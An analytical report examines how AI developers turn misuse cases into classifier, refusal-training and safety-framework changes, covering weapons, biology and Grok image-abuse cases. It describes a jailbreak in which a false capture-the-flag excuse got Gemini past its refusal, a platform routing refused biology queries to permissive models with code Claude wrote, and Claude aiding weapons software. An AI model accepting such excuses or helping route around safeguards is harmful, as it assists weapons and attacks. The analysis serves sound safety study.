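Three other cases also involved software for weapons:

- A user in China drafted specifications and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude played a hostile expert reviewer so that the user could improve each draft.
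- A small freelance team in Russia built software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested parts of it on real hardware.
- A researcher in China built about 16 modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. Midway through the project, the default scenario changed to 12 targets in Taiwan.

The last two cases involved buying and intelligence gathering. In Russia, a procurement manager used Claude to find intermediaries for restricted European goods and write emails that hid the real buyer. In China, a defence writer collected public information on microwave weapons and their suppliers for briefings to senior officials.

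These accounts easily meet the first step of the test. The diagnosis is reasonable too, at least for the Yemen group, because Anthropic explains how the group's members concealed their purpose. The change is less clear, because Anthropic says what the new classifiers are meant to detect but not what they learned from these cases or how they handle work spread over many sessions. It gives no before-and-after figures in its account of the weapons cases.

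The classifiers also fit some cases better than others. None of the six cases is mainly about explosives, so that part of the update probably had another source, such as an unpublished investigation or a general policy decision. A weapons classifier could plausibly have caught more of the work on guidance or drone software. The procurement manager's requests for quotes and supplier lists would have been much harder to catch because, as Anthropic points out, each looked ordinary on its own.

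Anthropic could test the link fairly directly. Its old safeguards blocked many of the Yemen group's requests, so it could run the new classifiers on the same sessions and publish the percentage of requests that each blocked. Those figures would reveal little about how to evade the classifiers. If the new classifiers did better, that would show they could have caught this group sooner, though it wouldn't prove they could catch the next one.

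### Grok's image limits

xAI's chatbot Grok can create and edit images, and in late 2025 and early 2026 people used it on the social network X to undress photographs of others. The abuse was easy to see because it produced images on a public platform. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, cites researchers who found that Grok had been producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Reuters' *Musk’s AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026) adds that they included images of women and children in minimal clothing, and that European lawmakers were calling for legal action.

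xAI responded in two stages. By 9 January it had restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. This might have discouraged some people, and a payment record makes a user easier to trace, but it left the same ability in the hands of anyone willing to pay. Critics called the decision insulting to victims and ineffective. It also had an obvious gap. According to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), people could still generate images in the separate Grok app without a subscription.

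On 14 January X's safety team announced a more direct restriction, saying it had put in place "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. DW reports that this applied to paying subscribers too. X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, a weaker rule because it applies only where such images are illegal.

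The next day The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still change pictures with Grok through an edit button, although X had said that only subscribers could now create or edit images. The newspaper's test didn't establish whether the block on revealing clothing worked.

By then Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok entirely, and Britain, the European Union and California had opened investigations. They were responding to the abuse, and opening an investigation does not establish how well xAI's safeguards worked before or after the change.

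On the five-step test, the misuse is better documented here than in any of the Anthropic cases, but mostly by outsiders. X's statement specifies what Grok should no longer do, but not why Grok accepted such requests before, or whether the new measure is a classifier, a change to the model or a rule in X's software. It includes no measure of the effect and no new risk assessment. According to ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok*, X also promised to remove illegal content, act against users who break its rules and report people seeking child abuse material to the police. X didn't say whether it would use the records from this enforcement to improve Grok.

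### Triggers and speed

| Change | Trigger | Time taken | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's cyber classifier | Amazon's report and US export controls | 18 days from the controls to the announced fix | Blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time |
| Fable 5's biology classifier | False positives that Anthropic expected | 59 days from launch | About 85% fewer fallbacks |
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers | Investigations of misuse, at least in part | Not stated | None |
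| Grok's image limits | Public abuse and the backlash to it | A few weeks to the first limit, then 5 days to the second | None from the company |

These times aren't strictly comparable because each is measured from a different kind of event. Anthropic has estimated that many classifier adjustments take one to ten days, so 18 days for the cyber classifier was fairly slow, but it also had to satisfy the government before Fable 5 could return. The 59 days for the biology update include the suspension, so users had access to the model for only about 40 of them.

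Whether people can still misuse a model during a repair matters as much as how fast the repair is. Nobody could use the Amazon technique on Fable 5 while the model was offline, though Anthropic's legitimate customers also lost access. Grok stayed available on X between its two restrictions, so paying users had several more days to make the kind of images that had caused the outcry. Taking the model offline was safer, but Anthropic did it only because a government order left it little choice.

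Outside pressure clearly determined how quickly the companies acted in the Amazon and Grok cases. Public disputes leave dates and documents behind, but an engineer who retrains a classifier the day after an account ban, in response to it, may leave no public record, so these cases don't show that companies act only under pressure. Anthropic might have deployed its weapons classifiers that quickly, but outsiders can't know unless it publishes when it found each case and when the classifiers went live.

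## What is disclosed about refusal training

Refusal training changes the model itself, whereas a company can replace a classifier within days without touching the model. Google has made the most direct public claims that misuse cases lead to changes to the model. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 threat report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google says it used intelligence about attackers to strengthen "both our classifiers and model". It repeats the claim for particular cases and adds that Gemini can now refuse to help with attacks of the same type.

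Google doesn't say how it strengthened "the model itself" in those cases. The phrase most naturally means training, but a new system prompt would also change how Gemini answers.

### The capture-the-flag excuse

In the most useful case, an attacker whom Google links to China asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system that someone had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The attacker then claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a competition in which people practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose. After that, Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system.

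The attacker kept using the excuse for several weeks, according to Joyce (2025) in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*. The attacker opened many later prompts with a line such as "I am working on a CTF problem" and used them for phishing, exploiting particular software and building web shells.

Google disabled the attacker's accounts and other assets and passed its findings to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. It says it has since strengthened its classifiers and the model, and that this helps Gemini refuse such requests. Google explains the misuse and the weakness clearly, since Gemini accepted an excuse that anyone could type, but it gives much less detail about the change. It doesn't give the date, name the Gemini version, describe any training examples or publish refusal rates from before or after. Earlier in the same section, it says only that it uses such insights to improve its classifiers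 and the security of its products, and doesn't mention the model.

It is also unclear what Gemini should have learned. Google points out that the same prompts would be harmless if they came from a real contestant. Google could train Gemini to keep refusing when a user offers only a new excuse. That would have helped in the first exchange, where the attacker changed the story after a refusal, but it would do little about the later prompts, which began with the excuse. To refuse those, Gemini would have to refuse real contestants too, or detect a detail that doesn't belong in a competition, such as the address of a company's mail server.

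### Seven claims in similar words

Google makes the claim about "the model itself" in seven passages of the November report, four of which end with the same sentence. Two oddities suggest that Google reused a stock paragraph, although the repetition alone could reflect a procedure that Google follows every time.

Joyce's summary of the report attaches the claim to PROMPTSTEAL, malware that Russian state hackers used against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL got its instructions from Qwen, an open model made by Alibaba, not from Gemini. In the full report, Google makes the claim about different malware, PROMPTFLUX, which did use Gemini.

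The other is in the February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google says there that it disrupted several groups because of their "operational security failures", and two sentences later it says that it strengthened the model. In November, the phrase referred to an Iranian group pasting a script into Gemini that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. The February passage follows accounts of several other groups, but Google doesn't describe a similar mistake by any of them.

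Neither oddity makes the claim false. Google could sensibly train Gemini to refuse a request that an attacker had sent to someone else's model. But the seven passages shouldn't count as seven separate pieces of evidence.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Google disabled accounts and says in general terms that changes "can be made" to classifiers and at the model level. It no longer says that any particular case changed the model. Google mentioned "in-model protections" when it announced the report but did not explain them. Mitchell's article on the September edition, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026), reports that Google fed its observations into "model safety systems", which could mean training, classifiers or both. Google may have changed what it does with misuse cases, or an editor may simply have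 cut the stock paragraph.

Attackers kept trying similar excuses. In November, Google described people posing as cybersecurity researchers. The February report describes a Chinese group that claimed to be a researcher trying out a hacking tool, and the May report describes another that told Gemini it was an expert auditing a router. These cases are poor evidence that the training failed, because some of the February activity may have come before any change and Google doesn't say how often Gemini refused either group. Google does say that Gemini refused a third group's attempts to build things that broke its rules.

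### How a case could reach the training data

Google's data rules limit how it could train on these cases. According to *Abuse monitoring*, Google keeps developers' Gemini API prompts and answers for 55 days to look for violations, and promises not to use data logged for this purpose to train or fine-tune any AI model. *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* makes the same promise to Google Cloud customers. Taken literally, the promise covers classifiers as well as Gemini. It doesn't extend to the consumer Gemini app, and Google doesn't say which product the capture-the-flag attacker used.

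The promise still allows training on what investigators learned. For example, the experimental malware PROMPTFLUX prompted Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. Google's investigators had samples of the malware containing the prompt, so engineers could build training examples from it without opening customer logs. For the capture-the-flag case, they could write new conversations in which someone is refused and then falsely claims the request is for a competition.

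Whether they did either of these things isn't public. Google's model card *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* describes the data for the later stages of training as instructions paired with responses, human preferences and examples of tool use. A refusal based on a banned account would fit into the first category, so the description isn't evidence for or against Google's claim. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on what they disclose, notes that Google doesn't reveal which sources of usage data it trains its flagship model on.

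Google discloses more about weaknesses that its own staff find. Its *Responsibility & Safety* page describes automated red-teaming, in which an internal team constantly attacks Gemini. Google says this has greatly improved Gemini's resistance to indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The victim of that attack is usually the user, so better resistance to it is little evidence of how Gemini treats users who are themselves attackers.

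Other companies' disclosures vary, but they leave a similar gap:

- **OpenAI** listed model behaviour among the things its disruptions improve, in the general statement from October 2025.
- **Anthropic** has said that staff who flag harmful outputs can work with its training teams. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it used what it learned in each case to strengthen its safeguards. The case study on the Chinese police mentions model training, but as work in progress.
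- **xAI** credits safety training with greatly improving Grok's resistance to attack. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports that users' jailbreaks succeeded on 1% to 2% of harmful chat requests. That rate is for the finished model, so it can't show how much the training helped, let alone whether a banned account contributed.
- **Microsoft** described a "break-fix" cycle for its Phi-3 models in 2024. Red-teamers attacked a model, and engineers added training data for the weaknesses they found and then tested it again.
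- **Meta** said in its 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 that it used lessons from red-teaming to improve its safety training data.

Microsoft and Meta describe how discovered weaknesses feed into training, but in both cases red teams find the weaknesses. None of these accounts traces a banned user's method through to a training example, a reward signal or a new rule for the model's behaviour. Companies seldom publish their safety training data, so this gap is weak evidence about what they do internally.

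### Why a higher refusal rate wouldn't settle it

If Google published refusal rates showing that its newest model refused far more of the capture-the-flag attacker's prompts than the previous one, the increase might still have nothing to do with that case. A new model can differ from the old one in its size, general training data, safety training and the way it reasons before answering, and any of these could make it more cautious. In the live product, a classifier blocking a request can also look the same as the model refusing it.

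Figures from real traffic would be even harder to interpret, because when attackers change their wording or move elsewhere, the new model receives different requests than the old one did.

A company could isolate the effect by training two otherwise identical versions of the new model, one with examples based on the case and one without. Engineers would switch off the classifiers and give both versions the same system prompt. They would then test both on the attacker's prompts, similar requests with excuses that neither version saw in training, and harmless questions from real contestants. The table shows the percentage of requests refused, with invented numbers.

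| Requests | Old model | New model without the case data | New model with the case data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own prompts | 20% | 55% | 95% |
| Similar requests with new excuses | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Questions from real contestants | 5% | 6% | 14% |

If the company published only the top row for the old model and the finished new one, readers would see refusals rise from 20% to 95%. But 35 of those 75 percentage points would have been gained without the case data. The case data adds only 10 points against new excuses, which matter most for the next attacker.

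Including the case data also makes the model refuse 8 more of every 100 questions from real contestants. If contestants send a thousand requests for every one from an attacker, the model would refuse about 800 more honest requests for each extra malicious one it stopped. A company might well decide to leave the case data out and watch for suspicious accounts instead.

Engineers could run this test without training a large model twice from scratch, by copying the model just before its safety training and running only the remaining stages on each copy. They should repeat those stages a few times, since two training runs can differ by chance. They should also make each request more than once, because refusals are inconsistent, as Grok's were in the Reuters test. They would need roughly 400 different requests to reliably detect a 10-point difference like the one in the middle row.

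The company would have reason to run the test even if it never published the results, because without it the company could spend months collecting cases that only make the model more annoying to use.

### Does training on one case help with others?

The middle row of the table depends on generalisation, meaning whether a model applies what it learned from some examples to situations that look different. Some of the closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), which reports experiments with different ways of training older Claude models to behave better. Models trained directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas did better on that test, but not on separate audits of their behaviour.

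Less direct training worked better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the fictional test fell to about zero. Stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) also helped.

These experiments concerned the model's own misbehaviour, not misuse by users, so the findings are only suggestive for refusal training. A model that refuses to cheat in a fictional dilemma might still believe a hacker who claims to be a student. The findings do point to a risk that engineers could train a model on capture-the-flag prompts, test it on more of the same and wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem. The model could still accept other excuses, such as the final university project and the article on cybersecurity that the Iranian group in Google's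 November report also used.

Jack Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He is summarising Anthropic's experience rather than reporting a measurement of refusals, but Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

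xAI's figures fit this warning, although they can't confirm it. Grok 4.20 complied with almost none of the harmful chat requests in xAI's basic test. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks using software tools, its violation rate was 30%. The tasks differ in more than their format, so it would be wrong to blame the whole difference on poor generalisation. But a company that looked only at chat refusals would get far too rosy a picture of how the model behaves as an agent.

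The *Rapid Response* experiments are more encouraging because a classifier trained on variants of a single observed attack blocked most altered versions of it. Engineers might be able to train the model's own refusals in a similar way, by varying the excuse while keeping the harmful request the same. The result may not transfer, though, because a classifier only has to detect attacks, while the model also has to keep answering legitimate requests.

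### Inside the model or around it

Speed is one reason to handle misuse outside the model, since retraining means checking again that the model can still write code, answer medical questions and do everything else its users expect. A separate classifier can also protect several models at once, whereas engineers would have to repeat a change to the model for every version still in use. Attackers don't always use the newest model. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor described in Google's May report, used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from an older series.

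A change to safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, is also easier to undo than refusal training. Anthropic, for example, relaxed its cyber classifiers for Fable 5.1. If a model has been trained to refuse, the company has to retrain it or keep a second version for approved users. Google Cloud lists a "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon, but the label doesn't show whether Google changed the model's training or only the filters around it.

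Refusal training can also do little about requests that look harmless one at a time, and Google's reports add several examples. HONESTCUE, malware from Google's February report, sends Gemini a fixed prompt requesting computer code. Google says the prompt isn't malicious in itself and is unlikely to seem so to anyone who doesn't know about the malware. PROMPTSPY uses Gemini to work out the position of buttons on a phone screen, as an app for blind users might. One North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts analysing known vulnerabilities. A security researcher might send any one of these prompts, but the whole series doesn't look like a researcher's work.

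The best argument for refusal training is that it still works where no classifier runs. The hackers behind PROMPTSTEAL reached Alibaba's Qwen model through Hugging Face, a site that hosts models from many developers, so Alibaba had no account to ban. They probably used stolen access tokens. Hugging Face could have cut off the tokens, but anyone can download the model, so the hackers could then have run it elsewhere. Any protection that Alibaba wanted to stay with the model had to come from training, and even that is imperfect because people who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing.

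Refusal training might not have stopped the PROMPTSTEAL attack. One of its prompts asked for a command to copy office documents, PDFs and text files from a user's folders into another folder. Someone backing up a laptop could ask for the same thing. The attacks that most need a safeguard inside the model may be the ones whose requests look most ordinary.

Training looks more promising when the model already detects the danger. Gemini in the capture-the-flag case, Claude in the Chinese police case and GPT-5 in the Reuters test all refused at first and then gave way. Engineers could collect such conversations, write variants with different requests and excuses, and train the model to keep refusing unless the user provides information that changes the risk. They would also need examples in which the first refusal was a mistake, or the model would learn to keep refusing honest users who explain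 their requests.

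## Whether misuse moves capability thresholds

Refusal training and classifiers affect how a model answers a request. Capability thresholds in safety frameworks concern how much harm the model could help someone do without any safeguards.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't name observed misuse as a reason to move a capability threshold, but they don't rule it out. All three allow for changes to the safeguards their frameworks require in response to misuse. OpenAI also draws on past deployments for the threat models behind its thresholds, which describe who might cause severe harm and how.

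### What counts as evidence

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse risks that have a threshold | Chemical and biological weapons | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
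| What shows that a model has crossed one | Evaluations and, where appropriate, other evidence | Evaluations, then a judgement on all the available evidence | Mainly evaluations, plus other information such as monitoring after release |
| Can misuse change the safeguards? | Yes: threat intelligence helps to assess jailbreaks | Yes: jailbreaks found in past deployments count as evidence | Yes: past misuse helps decide how strong they must be |
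| Can it change the threat model? | Not stated | Yes, as part of past deployment experience | Not stated, but incidents can change the risk assessment |
| Can it change the threshold? | Not stated | Possibly, through the threat model | Not among the listed sources for the yearly review, but the list is open-ended |

In Anthropic's list headed "Capability or usage threshold", "usage" means how heavily AI companies and governments rely on AI systems, not misuse. A system they rely on heavily would have enough access to do great damage if it turned to sabotage.

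Google is the most specific about safeguards. They have to be stronger if data suggest that people often try to misuse models at a given level of ability, and can be weaker if people rarely try. A company that is bad at noticing misuse could therefore have a reason to weaken its safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, argues that Google still relies on its own judgement, with limited external accountability, so outsiders may never learn whether a banned account affected a decision.

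OpenAI describes past deployments as an important source of information about existing risks, but says some new risks may need strong safeguards even though the harm has never happened. This is a good reason not to tie thresholds too closely to observed misuse, since a biological weapons threshold set only after the first attack would come too late to prevent that attack.

Anthropic lists threat intelligence, red-teaming and bug bounties as ways to keep assessing jailbreaks. Its policy updates page also still includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 to update its classifiers regularly with data from monitoring and incident response. Both measures concern safeguards rather than capability thresholds.

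Misuse could still bear directly on a threshold if criminals used a model to do what the threshold describes. Their success would show, without any test, that the model has that capability. OpenAI treats its own tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it, and a real attack can raise that lower bound.

One of Anthropic's cyber cases may come close to meeting a capability threshold. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion group, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. This attack might qualify, depending on how good the victims'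 defences were. But the attackers used Claude, and Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold that the case could count towards.

### Why thresholds have changed so far

Anthropic's changelog gives brief reasons for most changes to its thresholds, and none of those reasons is a misuse case. In October 2024 the company downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, because it no longer thought early versions of this ability required stronger safeguards. In July 2026 it rewrote its threshold for automated research after discussing internally how to measure it.

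The timing of one other change more strongly suggests a link to misuse. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, the same month it investigated most of its biology cases. In February, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had set the threshold at significant help for threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, in causing catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. The new threshold lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace scarce expertise. A well-funded team must be able to use it for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

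Anthropic says only that the revision better tracks "the threat model of concern". The timing is probably a coincidence. The scientists in the biology cases mostly wanted help with planning, analysis and writing in fields where they already worked, and that kind of help seems to count for less under the new wording than under the old. Anthropic's board also has to approve changes to the policy, which leaves little time for an investigation in May to shape a revision that month.

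In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, leaving no threshold for a type of misuse it saw regularly. By then it had been exposing influence operations for about a year. The risks didn't meet the framework's criteria, which include a plausible route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations instead.

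A real incident may have more influence on the next version of OpenAI's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach and early test results for another model, Astra, as signs of growing risk.

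The breach is evidence that real events can affect a framework, but it wasn't misuse by a customer. OpenAI's judgement about Astra also came from testing. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities, the higher of its two levels. After more evaluations, it announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level.

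### Five biology investigations

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes five biology cases, all involving people who appear to be working scientists. In two cases, the classifiers largely worked, and the users worked with weaker or competing models. In the other three, Claude did most or all of what the users asked.

The first began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project was to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could affect how well it spreads and evades immunity. The virus causes a painful and sometimes lasting illness. The application made the researchers look like civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had added a fallback to a competitor's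 model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began sending biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the routing code, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The classifier had stopped the chikungunya project's original request, but Claude helped edit later documents from the project, which described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function.

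In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says this is because classifiers protect its stronger models. That explanation is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the researcher had tried a stronger model first, and people also choose small models because they are cheap.

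Pushing someone towards a weaker model helps if that model can't do the dangerous part of the work, but it helps much less if a competitor offers an equally capable model with fewer safeguards. Evidence that users are moving to competitors could become an argument for relaxing safeguards. Google considers what other public models can do when it judges how much risk a release adds. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, but only if it says so publicly, the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

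The third case was a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft the whole application in about an hour. The research was about how these viruses evade the immune system, and the classifiers let it through because it focused on weakening a virus. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen that ability.

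By August, Opus 5 also answered biology questions that Fable 5's classifier blocked. It is less capable than Fable 5 and has its own classifiers, but a user redirected to it can evidently still get a lot of help with planning and paperwork.

The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers, antidepressants and other treatments. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic says its classifier left this work largely alone "by design". The classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, whereas these researchers were working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

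The toxin cases are therefore a different problem from the missed attacks that Sangfor uses to retrain its guardrail. Anthropic's classifier worked as its rules specified, so more training examples under the same rules wouldn't help. Anthropic would have to change what the classifier covers or who can use the model.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. This sweep is in some ways more informative than five hand-picked cases, because Anthropic selected the activity by where users worked rather than by how alarming their requests looked. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 worried it, or how often its classifiers intervened.

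### Dual-use science and unproven intent

Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities. A classifier can't reliably judge the purpose behind a request. If the same request could lead to a vaccine or a weapon, blocking it delays good research, and allowing it helps anyone who asks, including someone building a weapon. Anthropic therefore wants to know who its users are and which institutions they belong to, and to keep enough data to detect misuse. It would still use classifiers for the most dangerous material.

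A more sceptical reading is that Anthropic found scientists doing research in places where it doesn't sell Claude. It doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. Anyone in those countries, including a chemist working on painkillers, would need something like these users' hidden identities and rerouted connections to use Claude at all, however sinister those measures look. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the users for breaking its rules on supported regions.

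Some details are more worrying, especially the military institute and the deliberately vague progress reports. They aren't proof either, since military institutes also study vaccines and national programmes may have ordinary secrecy rules. Anthropic responds that a sophisticated weapons programme would try to look innocent, and that its own scientists might not know what it was for. It cites Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme in which most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

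That is a fair point, but it makes the suspicion very hard to disprove, because innocent-looking research fits both readings. Outsiders can't investigate further because Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries.

Biopreparat is also a hard case for trusted access. Many of its staff would have passed a check that they were real microbiologists with honest research plans. To catch such a programme, Anthropic would have to judge the institution and the government behind it, which would probably shut out many harmless scientists too.

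Still, the case for trusted access depends on dangerous and beneficial requests looking alike, which the cases illustrate well whether or not any of these five groups meant harm. They are much weaker evidence about whether Claude has crossed a capability threshold. They show who wants help with sensitive biology and how those people get access, which is mainly useful for building a threat model.

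### Which came first

The dates help to test whether these cases led to Anthropic's biology safeguards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic describes a plan to adjust safeguards for vetted partners |
| May 2026 | It finds the activity or bans the accounts in at least four of the five biology cases |
| 9 June 2026 | It launches Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked |
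| 7 August 2026 | It promises trusted access for biology |
| September 2026 | It publishes the cases |

The orthopoxvirus application is the one with no date. It probably came later than the others, because Fable 5 still fell back to Opus 4.8 when it launched in June, which suggests that Opus 5 wasn't yet available.

When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block in August, it said it had originally imposed the block because of the model's abilities and the need for caution. In its assessments, Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biology tasks and could give a malicious actor significant help. In September, Anthropic added that its 2025 models had tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer say the same of newer models. It did not cite a banned account as a reason in either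 explanation. The classifier that blocked the chikungunya request must also have existed before the request.

Trusted access also predates the cases, so the idea can't have come from them. It was part of the October 2024 plan, and by February 2026 Anthropic's policy already listed classifier exemptions for trusted users.

The five cases may have made Anthropic more confident in trusted access, or quicker to act on it. Anthropic knew about most of them before it promised trusted access in August, and probably before it launched Fable 5. In the August post, it warned that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The warning closely matches what Anthropic later said about the five cases, although the post cited a US intelligence assessment rather than the cases. They were still unpublished, so their absence from the post is weak evidence that they played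 no part. In September, Anthropic said that seeing such cases had contributed to its view that frontier biology needs trusted access.

Given these dates, the cases could have influenced either decision, but Anthropic might have made the same decisions without them. An internal record of why it chose the scope and timing of trusted access would be much better evidence than the order of its blog posts. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

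### From weapons cases to weapons tests

Misuse could also affect a framework more slowly, if investigators' findings lead to new capability tests and the results later lead to a threshold. Anthropic may have started this process for conventional weapons. Alongside the six weapons cases in its September report, it announced that its Frontier Red Team had developed new evaluations of weapons development and of "tactical intelligence targeting". The tasks include engineering a drone to strike a moving target and working out where people are from fragments of information. Anthropic reports that models are making consistent progress on the simulated tasks.

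The tests resemble some of the misuse that Anthropic found. A team in Russia had used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. An Iran-linked user had used it to compile handbooks for tracking US naval forces, drawing on photo captions, transponder data and other public sources. Anthropic says only that the red team developed the tests alongside the report. Investigators may plausibly have told the red team what real users were asking for, but a good red team could easily have thought of both tasks by itself.

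The weapons developers Anthropic banned already had expertise and access to hardware, so it is hard to know from the case files how much of their progress was due to Claude. They also used models that Anthropic had already released. Testers can give a new model the same task before release and measure whether it can do the parts that the users had to do themselves.

A high score would not currently cross any specific threshold. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research and lists weapons development among the fields where such research could threaten international security, but for now the company evaluates only AI research under it. The threshold also concerns models that can replace or dramatically accelerate large, top-tier research teams, which is far more than the drone team needed. The OpenAI and Google versions compared above have no threshold for conventional weapons.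 If Anthropic added a conventional weapons threshold and cited these cases, that would be a documented example of misuse leading to a threshold.

### What finding no cases means

Anthropic says that only one misuse case in its September report, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. This could mean that the safeguards on its strongest models work well, that few people have tried to misuse those models, or that Anthropic failed to detect other misuse. Which explanation is right matters a great deal under a rule like Google's, where rare misuse can justify weaker safeguards.

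Suppose that *n* cases of misuse occur, and that the company detects each one with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance that it sees none of them is:

(1 − d)^n

If ten people misused the model and the company had a 10% chance of detecting each case, it would have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of detecting none of them.

| Chance of detecting each case | Chance of finding none if there are 10 | Most cases that leave at least a 5% chance of finding none |
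|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 148 |
| 10% | 35% | 28 |
| 30% | 3% | 8 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 4 |

Finding no cases is still some evidence that there were none. Someone who initially considers zero cases and ten cases equally likely should become about 74% confident in zero if they believe the detection rate is 10%, and 99.9% confident if they believe it is 50%. The conclusion depends heavily on the detection rate, which Anthropic hasn't published for Fable or Mythos.

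Assuming independence is also optimistic. If all ten users split their work into harmless-looking pieces, Anthropic might catch all of them or none. In the extreme case, it would have a 10% chance of catching all ten and a 90% chance of catching none, compared with a 35% chance of catching none if detections were independent.

Anthropic's sentence is about the cases in its report, so a case had to be detected and also judged notable and novel enough to publish. If Anthropic detects half of all cases and would publish one in five of those, any given case again has a 10% chance of appearing in the report, and if there were ten cases, there would again be a 35% chance that none appeared. In the chapter on cyberattacks, Anthropic seems to make a stronger claim, that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. If that claim covers everything its investigators looked at, and not only the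 published cases, then the choice of which cases to publish doesn't affect it.

There are also ordinary reasons to expect few cases. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about 65 days of that period because of its June launch and suspension. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners. Some misuse from August may have come to light too late for the report. However, Anthropic required 30-day data storage for these models, which should have made misuse easier to detect than on models that some customers used with zero data retention.

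Fable 5's fallback to an Opus model makes the count harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it would record misuse of a fallback answer under Fable, Opus or both. A person could try to misuse Fable, get some help from Opus, and appear in the statistics only as an Opus user.

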